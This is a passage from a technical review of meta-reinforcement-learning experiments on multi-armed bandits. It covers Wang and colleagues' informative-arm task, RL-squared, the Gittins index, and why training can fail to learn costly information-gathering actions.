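| 1 | Informative | 0.2 | 7.4 | Informative | 0.2 | 12.0 |
| 2 | Arm 2 | 5 | 9.0 | Arm 2 | 5 | 14.8 |
| 3 | Arm 7 | 1 | 5.0 | Arm 2 | 5 | 12.2 |
| 4 | Arm 4 | 1 | 5.0 | Arm 2 | 5 | 9.0 |
| 5 | Arm 2 | 5 | 5.0 | Arm 2 | 5 | 5.0 |

In the early episode, the first pull gives a reward of only 0.2 but has a return of 7.4, because the return includes the two later rewards of 5. Random play has an average return of about 4.45. If the critic has learned this average, the first pull has an advantage of 2.95, and the update makes the informative arm more likely on the first pull of future episodes. The second pull has a larger advantage, so the update also makes arm 2 more likely after a reward of 0.2.

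Arms 7 and 4 also get some credit, although pulling them only delayed the next reward of 5. One episode is not enough to distinguish the useful pulls from the wasted ones. Over many episodes, pulling arm 2 after a payout of 0.2 leads to higher returns than pulling any other arm, and the credit for wasted pulls averages out.

Once the network plays the best strategy every time, the critic's estimate for the first pull should settle near that strategy's average return, 12.36. The episode in the table then has an advantage of −0.35, because the informative arm pays less for target 2 than on average. When the target is arm 10, the advantage is +0.45. These differences cancel out across the ten targets, so overall they don't shift the network's first choice.

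A one-step method would have more trouble learning the value of the first pull, because it would use only the pull's reward of 0.2 plus the critic's estimate of what follows. The pull could not get credit for its information until the critic had learned that a payout from the informative arm is followed by higher rewards. Mnih and colleagues describe this as a general weakness of one-step methods, in which a reward directly affects only the action that produced it and affects earlier actions slowly, over many updates. In the bandit experiment, the returns run to the end of the episode, so all five rewards count directly toward the value of the first pull.

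### Why the network needs to act at random early on

At the start of training, the informative arm is a bad choice because the network cannot yet use the arm's payout. If every later pull is random, the average return is 3.67 when the first pull is the informative arm and 4.52 when it is a candidate. The policy term therefore makes the network less likely to pull the informative arm at first. If the network stopped pulling that arm altogether, it would no longer receive the payouts it needs to learn from.

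Suppose that after pulling the informative arm, the network goes to the target in some episodes and plays at random in the rest. The informative arm becomes the better first choice once the network goes to the target in only about one episode in ten. But a network can also learn to search the candidates without using the code. If it searches well whenever it fails to use the payout, the informative arm becomes worthwhile only once the network uses the payout in about one episode in four. It therefore helps if the network learns the code before it becomes good at searching.

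Learning the code takes many episodes. A network that chooses at random pulls the informative arm first in one episode out of eleven, and it gets any particular payout from that pull, such as 0.2, in only one out of 110. It must then pick the right candidate, which happens by chance one time in eleven. Informative pulls later in the episode add some training.

The entropy term makes the network continue these attempts. If the later pulls stay the same, the policy term and the entropy term balance when the probability of each arm is proportional to $e^{Q(a)/\beta_e}$, where $Q(a)$ is the average return after pulling that arm. Early in training, $Q$ is 0.85 lower for the informative arm than for a candidate. With an entropy weight of 1.0, the network would still start with the informative arm in about one episode out of 24. With a weight of 0.05, the value that Wang and colleagues list for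 their first two bandit experiments, it would eventually do so less than once in 100 million episodes, though a network might learn the code before the probability falls that far. Wang and colleagues report no run of this experiment with a fixed entropy weight, so their results do not show whether the gradual reduction was necessary.

If the weight stayed at 1.0 until the end of training, a network that knew the target would still choose another arm on the last pull about 15% of the time. Lowering the weight to zero removes the reward for unpredictability and lets the network settle on a fixed choice. Wang and colleagues do not specify how quickly they lowered it. In one simulation in the 2018 article, Wang and Kurth-Nelson lowered it linearly from 1 to 0 over training, which is a reasonable choice for a replication.

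### How the network reads the informative payout

In most of the paper's experiments, the network receives the last reward as a single number. For the informative-arm task, Wang and colleagues used one-hot coding "to facilitate learning". Each possible reward has its own input, which is 1 when that reward has just occurred and 0 otherwise. The task has eleven possible rewards: 0.1 to 1.0 in steps of 0.1, and 5 for the target.

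With this coding, the network can learn each clue separately. The connections from the input for 0.2 can come to favour arm 2 without affecting the response to 0.3. If the reward were a single number, the same connections would carry every payout, and the network would have to turn a difference of 0.1 into a different choice of arm. A linear layer could do this, but it would need very large weights. For it to pick the right arm 99% of the time, its weights on the reward for neighbouring arms would have to differ by about 100. An LSTM has other ways to separate the values, so it might well learn the task from a single number, but more slowly.

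One-hot coding gives each payout value its own input but does not encode what the value means, so the network still has to learn that 0.2 from the informative arm points to arm 2. A reward of 1.0 activates the same input whether it comes from the informative arm or from a candidate, so the network needs the last-arm input to distinguish the two cases.

In the earlier example, arm 2 is the target. On the first pull, the step number indicates that the episode has just begun, and the network chooses the informative arm. Its next inputs are "informative arm" and "0.2", so it chooses arm 2. From then on, its inputs are "arm 2" and "5", and it keeps choosing arm 2 until the episode ends.

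The latest inputs are enough to determine the right choice at every step, so a network that received them could play the same strategy with no memory between pulls. The information from the first pull is needed only to choose the second, and after that the last-arm input identifies the target. The experiment shows that training can find the strategy, but it is weak evidence about how well the LSTM remembers information.

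### The reported result

After training, the network pulled the informative arm once, on the first pull, used the payout to identify the target, and pulled the target for the rest of the episode. Wang and colleagues call this the optimal long-run strategy, and the calculated totals for the task agree. In their figure caption, they write that the trained agent exploits the target "deterministically", meaning that it no longer varies its choice. They compared the network with Thompson sampling and UCB, neither of which used the informative arm to find the target.

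The caption also explains that a "suboptimal arm" is any arm other than the highest-paying one, whereas "optimal" describes the best strategy over the whole episode. The optimal strategy therefore makes one suboptimal pull per episode, on the informative arm. A search makes 3.5 on average, and an agent that tries a new candidate every time makes 4.5.

The comparison is informative about the two standard algorithms, but it does not test how well the network learns in general. The network had trained on this exact family of bandits, whereas Thompson sampling had the true prior and UCB had no training. The comparison did not include information-directed sampling, which would have chosen the informative arm from the rules alone.

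### Details missing from the published accounts

Wang and colleagues describe this experiment in two paragraphs, a figure and a column of settings. They do not state how many episodes they used to train or test the network. They used 20,000 episodes for training and 300 for testing in their first bandit experiment, but nothing in the paper indicates that they used the same numbers here.

They also do not report how many networks they trained on the task or how many of them learned to use the informative arm. The text refers to "the agent" in the singular. If they trained one network and it succeeded, the result shows that success is possible. If they trained many and chose the best, as they did in the first experiment, the success rate could have been low. They report results over many runs for several other experiments in the paper, but not for this one.

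Wang and colleagues report only one version of the task. They did not vary the reward given up by choosing the informative arm, the arm's position, its code or the length of the episode, so they give no evidence that the network would stop choosing the arm when the information was worth less than the reward given up. They also do not report training with the reward as a single number, which would show how much the one-hot coding helped.

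The paper also doesn't report which arms the networks without the reward input pulled on this task, which would have been a useful control. Such a network cannot use the informative arm's payout, so it should avoid that arm and earn 1.4 per pull on average from the candidates. If it had still pulled the informative arm first, the cause would have been something other than the information.

The task also has only ten possible bandits, one for each target. Training has almost certainly covered all of them many times, so a test episode can't present a new one. Wang and colleagues trained networks on one distribution of bandits and tested them on others in their experiment with two linked arms. A similar test here would need a new code, different payouts or some other change to the task.

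The team's later publications add little. *Multiple scales of task and reward-based learning* (Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2017), the slides for a workshop talk, illustrates the task with an informative payout of 0.3 and a reward of 5 on the third candidate, but gives no run counts or variants. The 2018 article leaves the task out. Its closest simulation has a safe arm that always pays 1 and a risky arm that sometimes pays 4. The agent must pull each arm five times before it can choose freely, so it first learns about the risky arm without having to decide whether the information is worth the reward it might give up.

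## What bandits without an informative arm can show: the RL-squared experiments

Duan and colleagues documented their bandit experiments more fully than Wang and colleagues documented the informative-arm task. Duan and colleagues report results for nine settings, each averaged over 1,000 bandits, and compare their network with seven other strategies. But because the arms of these bandits are independent, the experiments don't show whether the network would ever pull an arm known to be worse.

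### The network and its training

Each arm pays 1 or 0, with a success rate drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Duan and colleagues tested every combination of 5, 10 or 50 arms with 10, 100 or 500 pulls. Their network has 256 gated recurrent units (GRUs), a simpler relative of the LSTM with no separate memory cells. A GRU updates its hidden state by mixing the old state with a proposed new one:

$$h_t = (1 - z_t) \circ h_{t-1} + z_t \circ \tilde{h}_t,$$

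where $\tilde{h}_t$ is the proposal and the gate $z_t$, between 0 and 1, sets how much of it each unit accepts.

The outer loop uses trust region policy optimization (TRPO), which limits how far a single update can change the policy. Each update looks for weights that solve

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\pi_\theta(a \mid h)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid h)}\, A\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{old}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta)\right] \le 0.01.$$

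$A$ is the advantage, as in the 2016 DeepMind experiment, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. Duan and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.99, a batch size of 250,000 and up to 1,000 updates. If the batch size counts pulls, training could take up to 250 million pulls, or half a million bandits of 500 pulls each.

The comparison was demanding because Duan and colleagues gave the Bayesian strategies the true distribution of success rates and tuned the adjustable strategies separately for each of the nine settings.

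### The Gittins index

The strongest of these strategies is the Gittins index, which John Gittins published in 1979. It gives each arm a single number, and the agent pulls the arm with the highest number. For an arm with a given record of wins and losses, the index is

$$G = \sup_{\tau \ge 1} \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\tau-1} \gamma^t r_t\right]}{\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\tau-1} \gamma^t\right]},$$

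where $\tau$ is a rule for when to stop pulling the arm, which may depend on the rewards so far. The index is the highest average reward per discounted pull that any stopping rule can achieve. It also equals the fixed payout that would make the agent indifferent between taking that payout forever and trying the arm with the option of giving it up.

An untried arm with a uniformly distributed success rate has an expected payout of 0.5. Suppose the agent pulls it once, keeps it forever after a win and drops it after a loss. A win raises the expected success rate to 2/3, and with a discount factor of 0.75, all the pulls after the first have a combined weight of 3. The expected discounted payout is then 0.5 + 0.5 × 3 × 2/3 = 1.5, and the expected discounted number of pulls is 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2.5. Dividing the first by the second gives 0.6. A better rule also drops the arm if later pulls go badly,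 which raises the index to 0.6211.

That is the value in Gittins's own table, part of which appears in *Gittens Index* (2019), a page on Statistics.com. The counts in the table start at one win and one loss to represent the uniform prior. Without those two, the entries read as follows:

| Actual results so far | Expected payout | Gittins index |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.500 | 0.621 |
| One win | 0.667 | 0.747 |
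| One loss | 0.333 | 0.426 |
| One win, one loss | 0.500 | 0.576 |

An agent using the index stays with an arm after a win and switches to an untried arm after a loss. It also switches to an untried arm after one win and one loss, although both arms have the same expected payout. The untried arm is more uncertain, so it is more likely to be very good.

Always pulling the arm with the highest Gittins index is optimal if the arms are independent and rewards are discounted over an endless series of pulls. In a short episode, a network trained for that exact length can do slightly better by exploiting sooner. In *The Gittins Index*, Scully and Terenin (2025) write that the index also optimally solves other problems, including some in queueing and search, but stress that the range of such problems is limited.

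Bandits with an informative arm fall outside that range, because the index is computed for each arm separately. In the 2016 task, with a discount factor of 0.8, a candidate has an index of 2.43, based on pulling it once, then keeping it if it pays 5 and dropping it if it pays 1. The informative arm's index cannot exceed 1.0, the most that arm ever pays. An agent that followed these indices would search the candidates, as Thompson sampling does. The best strategy for independent arms therefore fails on this task, because the information has to come from an inferior arm.

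### The scores

The table gives the average total reward in four of the nine settings.

| Pulls | Arms | Random | Greedy | Thompson sampling | UCB | Gittins index | RL-squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 5.0 | 6.6 | 5.7 | 6.7 | 6.6 | 6.7 |
| 100 | 10 | 49.9 | 77.1 | 76.7 | 82.4 | 82.8 | 83.5 |
| 500 | 5 | 249.8 | 380.6 | 402.0 | 405.8 | 405.8 | 401.6 |
| 500 | 50 | 249.6 | 402.8 | 427.2 | 457.6 | 463.7 | 438.9 |

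The greedy strategy always pulls the arm with the highest estimated success rate. With 10 pulls and 5 arms it scores 6.6, 0.1 less than the trained network, so deliberate exploration adds little to the score. The greedy strategy also explores somewhat by accident, because each arm starts with an estimate of 0.5. A loss on the first pull lowers that arm's estimate to 1/3, and the agent switches to an untried arm.

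With 500 pulls and 50 arms, exploration matters much more. The best of 50 arms has an average success rate of 50/51, so an agent that knew from the start which arm was best would collect about 490 rewards. The greedy strategy falls about 87 short of that, the RL-squared network 51 and the Gittins index 26. A greedy agent can settle on an arm that wins three quarters of the time and never find out that several others almost always win. The network avoids much of this shortfall, but UCB does better.

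Results on smaller problems are closer to optimal. On two independent arms, Wang and colleagues found that their network had lower regret than Thompson sampling and UCB but higher regret than the Gittins index. In *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (2020), Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues trained LSTM networks on two-armed bandits with 20 pulls. Over ten training runs, the networks earned almost exactly as much as the Gittins index. The researchers caution that training may not reach the optimal policy on harder tasks.

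### Whether the network or the training falls short

Duan and colleagues' network trailed the Gittins index with 50 arms and 500 pulls. To find out why, they used supervised learning to train the same architecture to copy the Gittins strategy's recorded choices. On new bandits, this network performed as well as the Gittins strategy. A network of this size can therefore store and use the information the strategy needs, so the shortfall comes from reinforcement learning.

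Copying is easier than reinforcement learning because the network receives the correct choice at every pull, rather than having to work out from noisy totals which of 500 choices helped. The training objective may also explain part of the gap. With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward 100 pulls away has a weight of 0.37 and one 400 pulls away a weight of 0.02. The reported score counts all rewards equally, so training rewarded exploration less than the score did.

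Later work on other architectures mostly supports this diagnosis. *A Simple Neural Attentive Meta-Learner* (Mishra, Rohaninejad and colleagues, 2017) replaced the recurrent network with one that can access earlier pulls directly, and also trained it with TRPO. With 50 arms and 500 pulls, the new network scored 442.6, closing about 15% of the gap between the recurrent network and the Gittins index. With 1,000 pulls, it closed 44% of the gap, scoring 889.8 against 847.4 for a recurrent network and 944.1 for the index. The architecture therefore seems to matter more in very long episodes, as Duan and colleagues had expected.

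*Transformers can reinforcement learn to approximate Gittins Index* (Petrov, Vyas and Janson, 2024) identified one way training goes wrong. Transformers trained by reinforcement learning alone tended to settle on policies that favoured certain arms for no reason. With 10 arms and 100 pulls, an ordinary transformer scored 80.7, below the Gittins index at 82.8. Adding a penalty for treating arms unequally raised the score to 83.1 without changing the architecture, so the ordinary transformer was already capable of the better policy. With 50 arms the penalty did not help, but averaging the network's output over versions of the history with the arms relabelled, which forces it to treat all arms alike, raised the score from 81.2 to 84.5.

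That remedy improves scores on independent arms but would be harmful in the informative-arm task. Before the first pull, no history distinguishes one arm from another, so a network that has to treat all eleven arms alike gives each the same probability. It would start with the informative arm, the choice this task tests, in only one episode out of eleven.

### Why a high score is not evidence of paying for information

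An optimal agent sometimes gives up immediate reward even when the arms are independent. Suppose one arm is known to win 60% of the time and another is untried. With a discount factor of 0.75, the untried arm has the higher index (0.621 against 0.6), so the optimal agent pulls it even though the expected reward on that pull is 0.1 lower.

The agent learns only about the untried arm from this pull, so the information is useful only if the agent may pull that arm again. The pull is a bet that the arm's success rate is above 60%. An agent can make the same bet without estimating the value of information, as long as it favours arms that might be the best. Thompson sampling, for example, would pull the untried arm 40% of the time, because that is the probability that the arm's success rate is above 60%.

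In the 2016 task, by contrast, the agent has learned that the informative arm is not the best arm, so the only reason to pull it is to choose better among the other arms later.

When the arms are independent, an agent can match the RL-squared network's score without ever pulling an arm that it knows to be inferior. Thompson sampling never pulls such an arm, and with 500 pulls and 5 arms it collects 402.0, compared with 401.6 for the network. In the 2016 task, by contrast, Thompson sampling earns 11.0 on average, while an agent that starts with the informative arm earns 20.55.

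An average score may not even show whether an agent explores enough to keep pulling the best arm. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Greedy Wins*, trained language models on five-armed bandits and compared them with standard strategies over 64 episodes of 300 pulls. A greedy strategy, Thompson sampling and a model trained on the bandit's own rewards all earned between 1.00 and 1.01 per pull on average. But in 16 of the 64 episodes, the greedy strategy never pulled the best arm from the 50th pull on. This happened in one episode with the trained model and in none with Thompson sampling.

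### Exploration without credit for later rewards

If an agent explores because it expects the information to increase later rewards, it should stop exploring when training no longer counts those rewards. *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration* (Rentschler and Roberts, 2025) tested this on three-armed bandits with independent arms that give a reward of 1 or 0.

Their agent is Llama 3.2 3B, a pretrained language model, fine-tuned to estimate the value of each arm from a written record of past pulls and rewards. It then pulls the arm with the highest estimate. They trained it as a deep Q-network, an algorithm that adjusts the estimate $Q$ for the arm just pulled towards the target

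$$r_t + \gamma \max_a Q(h_{t+1}, a),$$

where $h_{t+1}$ is the record including the latest reward. The training data came from random play. After each pull the bandit changed with probability $1/n$, so the agent had an average of $n$ pulls on each bandit. They normalized the scores so that random play earns 0 and an agent that knows the best arm earns 1.

With $n = 30$, a record of 1,024 tokens (the units in which a language model reads text) and a discount factor of 0.9, the agent scored 0.704, compared with 0.614 for Thompson sampling. Rentschler and Roberts then tested the effects of shortening the time on each bandit and shortening the record separately.

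| Average pulls per bandit | Score | Length of record (tokens) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.704 | 1,024 | 0.704 |
| 10 | 0.509 | 256 | 0.792 |
| 3 | 0.325 | 128 | 0.574 |
| 1 | 0.043 | 64 | 0.547 |
| | | 32 | −0.052 |

With one pull per bandit on average, earlier results are rarely useful, and the agent does about as well as chance. The effect of memory is less regular. The agent scored higher with a record of 256 tokens than with one of 1,024, and its performance collapsed only between 64 and 32 tokens. These results show that the agent needs to remember rewards from the current bandit and have time to use them. A greedy agent needs the same, so the results do little to explain why the agent tries new arms.

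When the discount factor is set to zero, the target is just $r_t$, so training gives the agent no credit for information it gains by pulling an arm. Rentschler and Roberts expected exploration to disappear, but the agent kept exploring and its performance hardly fell. They attribute this to a "pseudo-Thompson Sampling effect", in which small differences in the record shift the model's estimates so that each estimate resembles a random draw from the rewards the arm might give. Pulling the arm with the highest estimate is then close to Thompson sampling.

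Rentschler and Roberts's evidence for this mechanism is that the agent's choices vary widely between runs at first and become more consistent with experience. Purely greedy play could produce the same pattern, because early wins and losses differ between runs and would lead a greedy agent to different arms. Greedy play could also account for much of the agent's score. In Duan and colleagues' results, the greedy strategy did at least as well as Thompson sampling in all six settings with 100 pulls or fewer. Rentschler and Roberts compared their agent with a strategy that sometimes chooses at random, but not with a purely greedy one. They acknowledge that the mechanism has no theoretical proof.

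Even close agreement with Thompson sampling would not show that an agent samples from correct beliefs. In *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning A Posterior Sampler?* (2026), Chen, Du and colleagues trained transformers on bandits by supervised learning, and one version had almost the same regret as Thompson sampling. But its choices changed systematically when the same pulls and rewards appeared in a different order, which would not affect an agent that sampled from correct beliefs.

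Rentschler and Roberts also trained their agent on Frozen Lake, a small grid where it has to reach a goal without falling into holes. The agent made several attempts on each map and earned more for reaching the goal quickly. It scored 0.670 when training counted rewards from later attempts and 0.408 when it didn't. Counting later rewards clearly helped here, though the agent still did much better than chance without them.

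The researchers suggest that rewards many steps away are harder to estimate, so the pseudo-Thompson effect becomes less accurate. The drop could equally have happened because the agent no longer had a reason to gather information for later attempts. The grid cannot separate these two causes, because an unfamiliar route may lead to the goal within the same attempt, so exploring it is again partly an attempt to get reward.

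### How an informative arm would separate the explanations

In the 2016 task, the competing explanations predict different first pulls. An agent that values later rewards should choose the informative arm. A greedy agent trained only on immediate reward should choose a candidate, because a candidate's reward averages 1.4 and the informative arm's averages 0.55. An agent that draws from the possible immediate rewards should also choose a candidate. Every candidate gives at least 1 and the informative arm at most 1.0, so the informative arm can at best tie for the highest draw. Even if the agent drew each arm's reward separately, such a tie would occur on only about 3.5% of first pulls.

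| Explanation for exploring | Three-armed bandit with independent arms | First pull in the 2016 task |
|---|---|---|
| The agent values later rewards | Tries uncertain arms | Informative arm |
| The agent draws from possible immediate rewards | Tries uncertain arms | A candidate |
| The agent is greedy and moves on after losses | Tries some new arms | A candidate |

Rentschler and Roberts's training method suits this test because the agent trains on random play, which pulls the informative arm about once in every eleven pulls. The agent therefore sees the arm's payouts regularly even when the discount factor is zero. The experimenter could check what the agent has learned by forcing it to pull the informative arm first. If it then goes straight to the target, but picks a candidate when free to choose its first pull, it has learned to use the payout and has no incentive to seek it.

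Training more agents with discount factors between 0 and 0.9 would make the test more precise. In episodes of five pulls, starting with the informative arm becomes the better choice at a discount factor of about 0.22, so agents that weigh later rewards correctly should change their first pull near that value. If an agent trained with a discount factor of zero still started with the informative arm, neither later rewards nor Thompson-like sampling could explain it, and the experimenter would have to look for a fault in the task or the training.

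## Why training can fail to find a costly informative action

Training does not always produce an agent that pulls the informative arm, even when it counts later rewards. Early in training, the arm looks bad because the network cannot yet use the information in the arm's payout. If the network then stops pulling the arm, it cannot learn to use that information.

Liu, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *Decoupling Exploration and Exploitation for Meta-Reinforcement Learning without Sacrifices*, call this a chicken-and-egg problem. Norman and Clune (2023), in *First-Explore, then Exploit*, describe how it develops:

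1. A newly initialized network cannot yet use information reliably.
2. Exploratory pulls therefore lower its total reward.
3. Training makes those pulls less likely.
4. With few exploratory pulls, the network gets too little practice to learn to use information.

Norman and Clune expect this failure wherever exploring sacrifices immediate reward and the agent can recover the loss only by exploiting reliably afterwards. The informative arm of the 2016 task fits that description. Its first pull gives up 0.85 in reward on average, and an agent that ignores the payout never recovers this loss.

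### A clue that costs nothing

Liu and colleagues studied this failure in a bandit where taking the informative action loses no reward, because only the second of the two pulls in each episode counts towards the score. One action on the first pull reveals which problem the agent faces, and the others reveal nothing. In each problem, exactly one action gives a reward of 1 on the second pull, and the rest give 0.

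To leave out the complications of neural networks, they used tabular Q-learning, which stores a separate value estimate for every situation. Their stand-in for RL-squared values each first action by the best result it expects on the second pull:

$$\hat{Q}_1(a) \leftarrow \max_{a'} \hat{Q}_2(\tau_a, a'),$$

where $\tau_a$ is what the agent has observed after taking action $a$. The revealing action leads to a different observation in each problem, and the agent has to learn the right response to each one separately. Until it has done so, the revealing action has a low estimate. An uninformative action followed by a guess succeeds one time in eight if there are eight actions, so at first it can easily have the higher estimate. An agent that picks its highest-rated action except for a random choice with probability $\varepsilon$ then takes the revealing action only about once in $|A|/\varepsilon$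 episodes, where $|A|$ is the number of actions. With eight actions and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, that is once in 80.

DREAM, Liu and colleagues' method, uses a label for each problem during training. A decoder learns to predict the label from the result of the first pull, and the first action gets more credit when the prediction is better. This credit doesn't depend on the second pull, so the revealing action gets a high value before the agent has learned to use the information.

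Liu and colleagues prove that when there are as many problems as actions, DREAM needs on the order of $|A| \log |A|$ samples to settle on the revealing action, while the stand-in for RL-squared needs at least on the order of $|A|^3 \log |A|$. With eight actions, the second figure is 64 times the first, ignoring constant factors. If each pull becomes a sequence of $H$ actions, $|A|$ becomes $|A|^H$ and the gap grows exponentially with $H$.

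The proof assumes that the agent acts at random throughout training. Such an agent cannot avoid the revealing action, so the proof shows only that the action is slow to get credit for the information it provides. The proof also uses a strict standard, counting samples until the right first choice is guaranteed to last. The evidence for avoidance comes from simulations in which the agent mostly followed its own estimates. Its estimate of the revealing action's value stayed low for a long time, but learning sped up once that estimate exceeded the others, and the simulated agent did eventually learn.

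Because the first pull's reward doesn't count, the experiment tests whether training discovers that information is useful, not whether an agent will give up reward to get it. It shows that training can fail to find an informative action even when taking that action loses no reward. A grid-world experiment with neural networks in the same paper supports this. In the grid world, touching a map reveals where four buses go. Liu and colleagues trained E-RL², a variant of RL-squared that ignores all rewards during the exploration phase, so it lost no reward by looking at the map. After a million steps it earned no more than an agent that doesn't explore, while DREAM read the map and then took the right bus. The results are averaged over only three seeds.

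### A safe arm that stops exploration

Exploration does reduce expected immediate reward in Norman and Clune's bandit, which has ten arms and lasts 100 pulls. The first arm is safe. It always gives a reward of 0.5, so the agent learns nothing by pulling it. The average rewards of the other nine arms are drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and each pull adds noise. Trying an unknown arm therefore yields 0.5 less than the safe arm on average. But the best of the nine gives about 1.49 on average, so an agent that finds it early can collect far more than the 50 it would get from the safe arm alone.

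They trained RL-squared and their own method, First-Explore, five times each, and repeated the experiment with a safe arm that paid 0. The table gives the average totals.

| Method | Safe arm pays 0.5 | Safe arm pays 0 |
|---|---|---|
| First-Explore | 127.7 | 128.4 |
| Thompson sampling | 123.3 | 122.7 |
| UCB | 116.8 | 116.1 |
| RL-squared | 56.1 | 117.9 |

When the safe arm gave a reward of 0.5, four of the five RL-squared networks pulled only that arm and scored exactly 50. Judging from the average, the fifth scored about 80.

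The most informative comparison is between the two RL-squared scores. The average score fell by more than half when the safe arm's reward was raised, even though that change can only increase the total reward available. RL-squared learned to explore and exploit this kind of bandit when exploring didn't mean giving up expected reward, so the failure isn't due to a lack of memory. Norman and Clune also searched for good RL-squared settings separately for each version, which makes poor tuning a less likely explanation.

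The comparison between RL-squared and First-Explore is harder to interpret because the two methods differ in more than their objectives. First-Explore used a transformer and a new training procedure. It also led by 10.5 points when the safe arm gave a reward of 0, and avoiding the trap cannot explain this part of its lead.

None of the nine unknown arms is informative in the sense of the 2016 task, because their payouts are independent. The experiment shows that an immediate loss of reward can stop a network from learning to test promising arms. It does not show whether the same loss would stop the network from learning to use an inferior arm that gives information about the others.

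### Whether longer training would help

Norman and Clune write that RL-squared and similar methods fail regardless of how long they train, but the learning curves that support this come from another task, the Dark Treasure Rooms. In the bandit, RL-squared was still improving after 10 hours, so they extended its runs to 40 hours, twice as long as First-Explore's. Its score of 56.1 after 40 hours may therefore not be its limit. The fifth network also shows that training can move at least partly away from the safe arm.

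The evidence from the treasure rooms is stronger. Each room is a grid of 81 squares with eight hidden objects, worth anything from −4 to 2. The agent sees only its own coordinates, and it plays ten rounds of nine steps in the same room. An unfamiliar object is worth −1 on average. One in three is positive, with an average value of 1, so finding an object and returning to it $n$ times if it is good earns

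$$-1 + \frac{n}{3}.$$

Exploring is worthwhile only if the agent would make more than three such returns. An agent that stands still earns 0.

RL-squared and VariBAD, which also trains an explicit estimate of the current task, both learned to stand still almost immediately. Each scored 0.2, while First-Explore scored 2.0. HyperX adds a bonus for visiting new situations and shrinks it to zero during training. It moved around at first but stopped as the bonus faded. When it was trained for ten times as long, this happened ten times more slowly.

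When Norman and Clune narrowed the range of values so that slightly more than one return to an object was enough to offset the loss from exploring, RL-squared still scored 0.4, against 4.4 for First-Explore. When every object was worth at least 0, RL-squared scored 7.2. When objects could have negative values, the RL-squared agents settled so completely on standing still that more training of the same kind seems unlikely to help them.

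### Why the 2016 network could escape

Wang and colleagues used essentially the same method as RL-squared, and their network learned to pay for the clue. The payoffs of their task suggest one reason. Suppose an agent pulls the informative arm first, then names the target correctly with probability $q$ and stays with its choice. Its expected total is

$$0.55 + 4\,(5q + 1 - q) = 4.55 + 16q.$$

An agent that chooses candidates at random earns 7.0, so the informative arm is the better first choice once $q$ exceeds 0.153. Chance alone gives a $q$ of 0.1. Compared with an agent that searches the candidates skilfully and earns 11.0, the informative arm is better only if $q$ exceeds 0.40. With the discount factor of 0.8 that Wang and colleagues used in training, the thresholds rise to 0.19 and 0.41. These earnings and thresholds are calculated from the payoffs, not measured from the trained network.

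A network can get close to the lower threshold by learning a single clue. If it always chooses arm 2 after a payout of 0.2 and guesses after the other nine payouts, its accuracy is 0.19. That is above the threshold without discounting and almost exactly at it with discounting, so learning a second clue would put the network above the threshold in both cases. To beat a skilled searcher, it would need to learn four of the ten clues.

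The one-hot reward input may have helped most here, because it lets the network learn one clue at a time, and learning only some of the clues is already useful.

A similar calculation for the safe-arm bandit gives a higher threshold. Suppose an agent tries each of the nine unknown arms once, which earns 0 on average, and has 91 pulls left. On each of these it pulls the best arm with probability $q$ and otherwise one of the other nine at random. To earn more than the 50 points from the safe arm, it needs $q$ to be above about 0.41, while chance is again 0.1. Learning to respond to one particular payout doesn't help here either, because the payouts are continuous and noisy.

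The accuracy threshold depends on what the agent does when it misses. If it returned to the safe arm instead of picking at random, an accuracy of 0.05 would be enough. But a network learns to return to the safe arm by learning to avoid the unknown ones, and by then it rarely observes their rewards. The milder treasure rooms fit this explanation. An agent there needed to return to a good object in little more than one of the nine remaining rounds, yet RL-squared still learned to stand still. A low threshold therefore helps only if the network keeps exploring long enough to reach it.

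The 2016 task is more forgiving in this respect too. A network that avoids the informative arm still pulls candidate arms, sometimes hits the target, and can learn to repeat an arm that has just given a reward of 5. This gives it practice in using rewards, but also makes it a better searcher and so raises the accuracy it needs. A network that pulls only the safe arm receives 0.5 every time and has nothing to learn from. The gain from giving up is also much smaller in the 2016 task. Avoiding the informative arm raises the total from 6.6 under random play to 7.0, whereas always pulling the safe arm raises it from about 5 to 50.

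### What the entropy schedule may have added

Wang and colleagues lowered the weight of the entropy term from 1.0 to 0 during training, which kept their network pulling the informative arm while that arm still looked bad. How well this would work in the safe-arm bandit depends on how large the weight is relative to the rewards. The table is calculated from the same balance between the policy and entropy terms that led the network to choose the informative arm on one first pull in 24. The middle column is for a network that has learned only that the safe arm gives 0.5 more reward than the others on average. The last column is for a network on its final pull that has identified the arm that gives 1.5, when the other unknown arms give 0.

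| Entropy weight | Pulls of unknown arms before the network can use them | Pulls of the best arm once the network knows it |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 85% | 32% |
| 0.3 | 63% | 92% |
| 0.05 | 0.04% | Almost 100% |

At a weight of 1.0, the network explores constantly but exploits too poorly to benefit. At 0.05, it would exploit well but almost never tries an unknown arm. A weight that falls slowly passes through values such as 0.3, where the network can do both, so it has a chance to learn to exploit while it still explores. In the 2016 task, the rewards are larger, so a network can exploit fairly well even at a weight of 1.0.

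Norman and Clune give their exact RL-squared settings in a configuration file but do not report the effect of the entropy weight separately, so it is unclear whether a better schedule would have freed the four stuck networks. It might not have, because HyperX's bonus also started high and faded, yet in the treasure rooms its agent mostly revisited squares and never learned to exploit what it found. Continued movement is useful only if it produces information and the agent learns to act on it.

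### How a safe arm would change the 2016 task

Adding a safe arm to the 2016 task makes the choice between reward and information closer, but it also makes it harder for training to find the informative arm. The formula $4.55 + 16q$ can be used to calculate how accurately a network must pick the target for the informative arm to beat each alternative, assuming that it pulls an ordinary candidate whenever it misses.

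| Alternative over five pulls | Expected total | Accuracy needed |
|---|---|---|
| Random candidates | 7.0 | 0.15 |
| Safe arm paying 2 | 10.0 | 0.34 |
| Skilled search | 11.0 | 0.40 |
| Safe arm paying 3 | 15.0 | 0.65 |
| Safe arm paying 4 | 20.0 | 0.97 |

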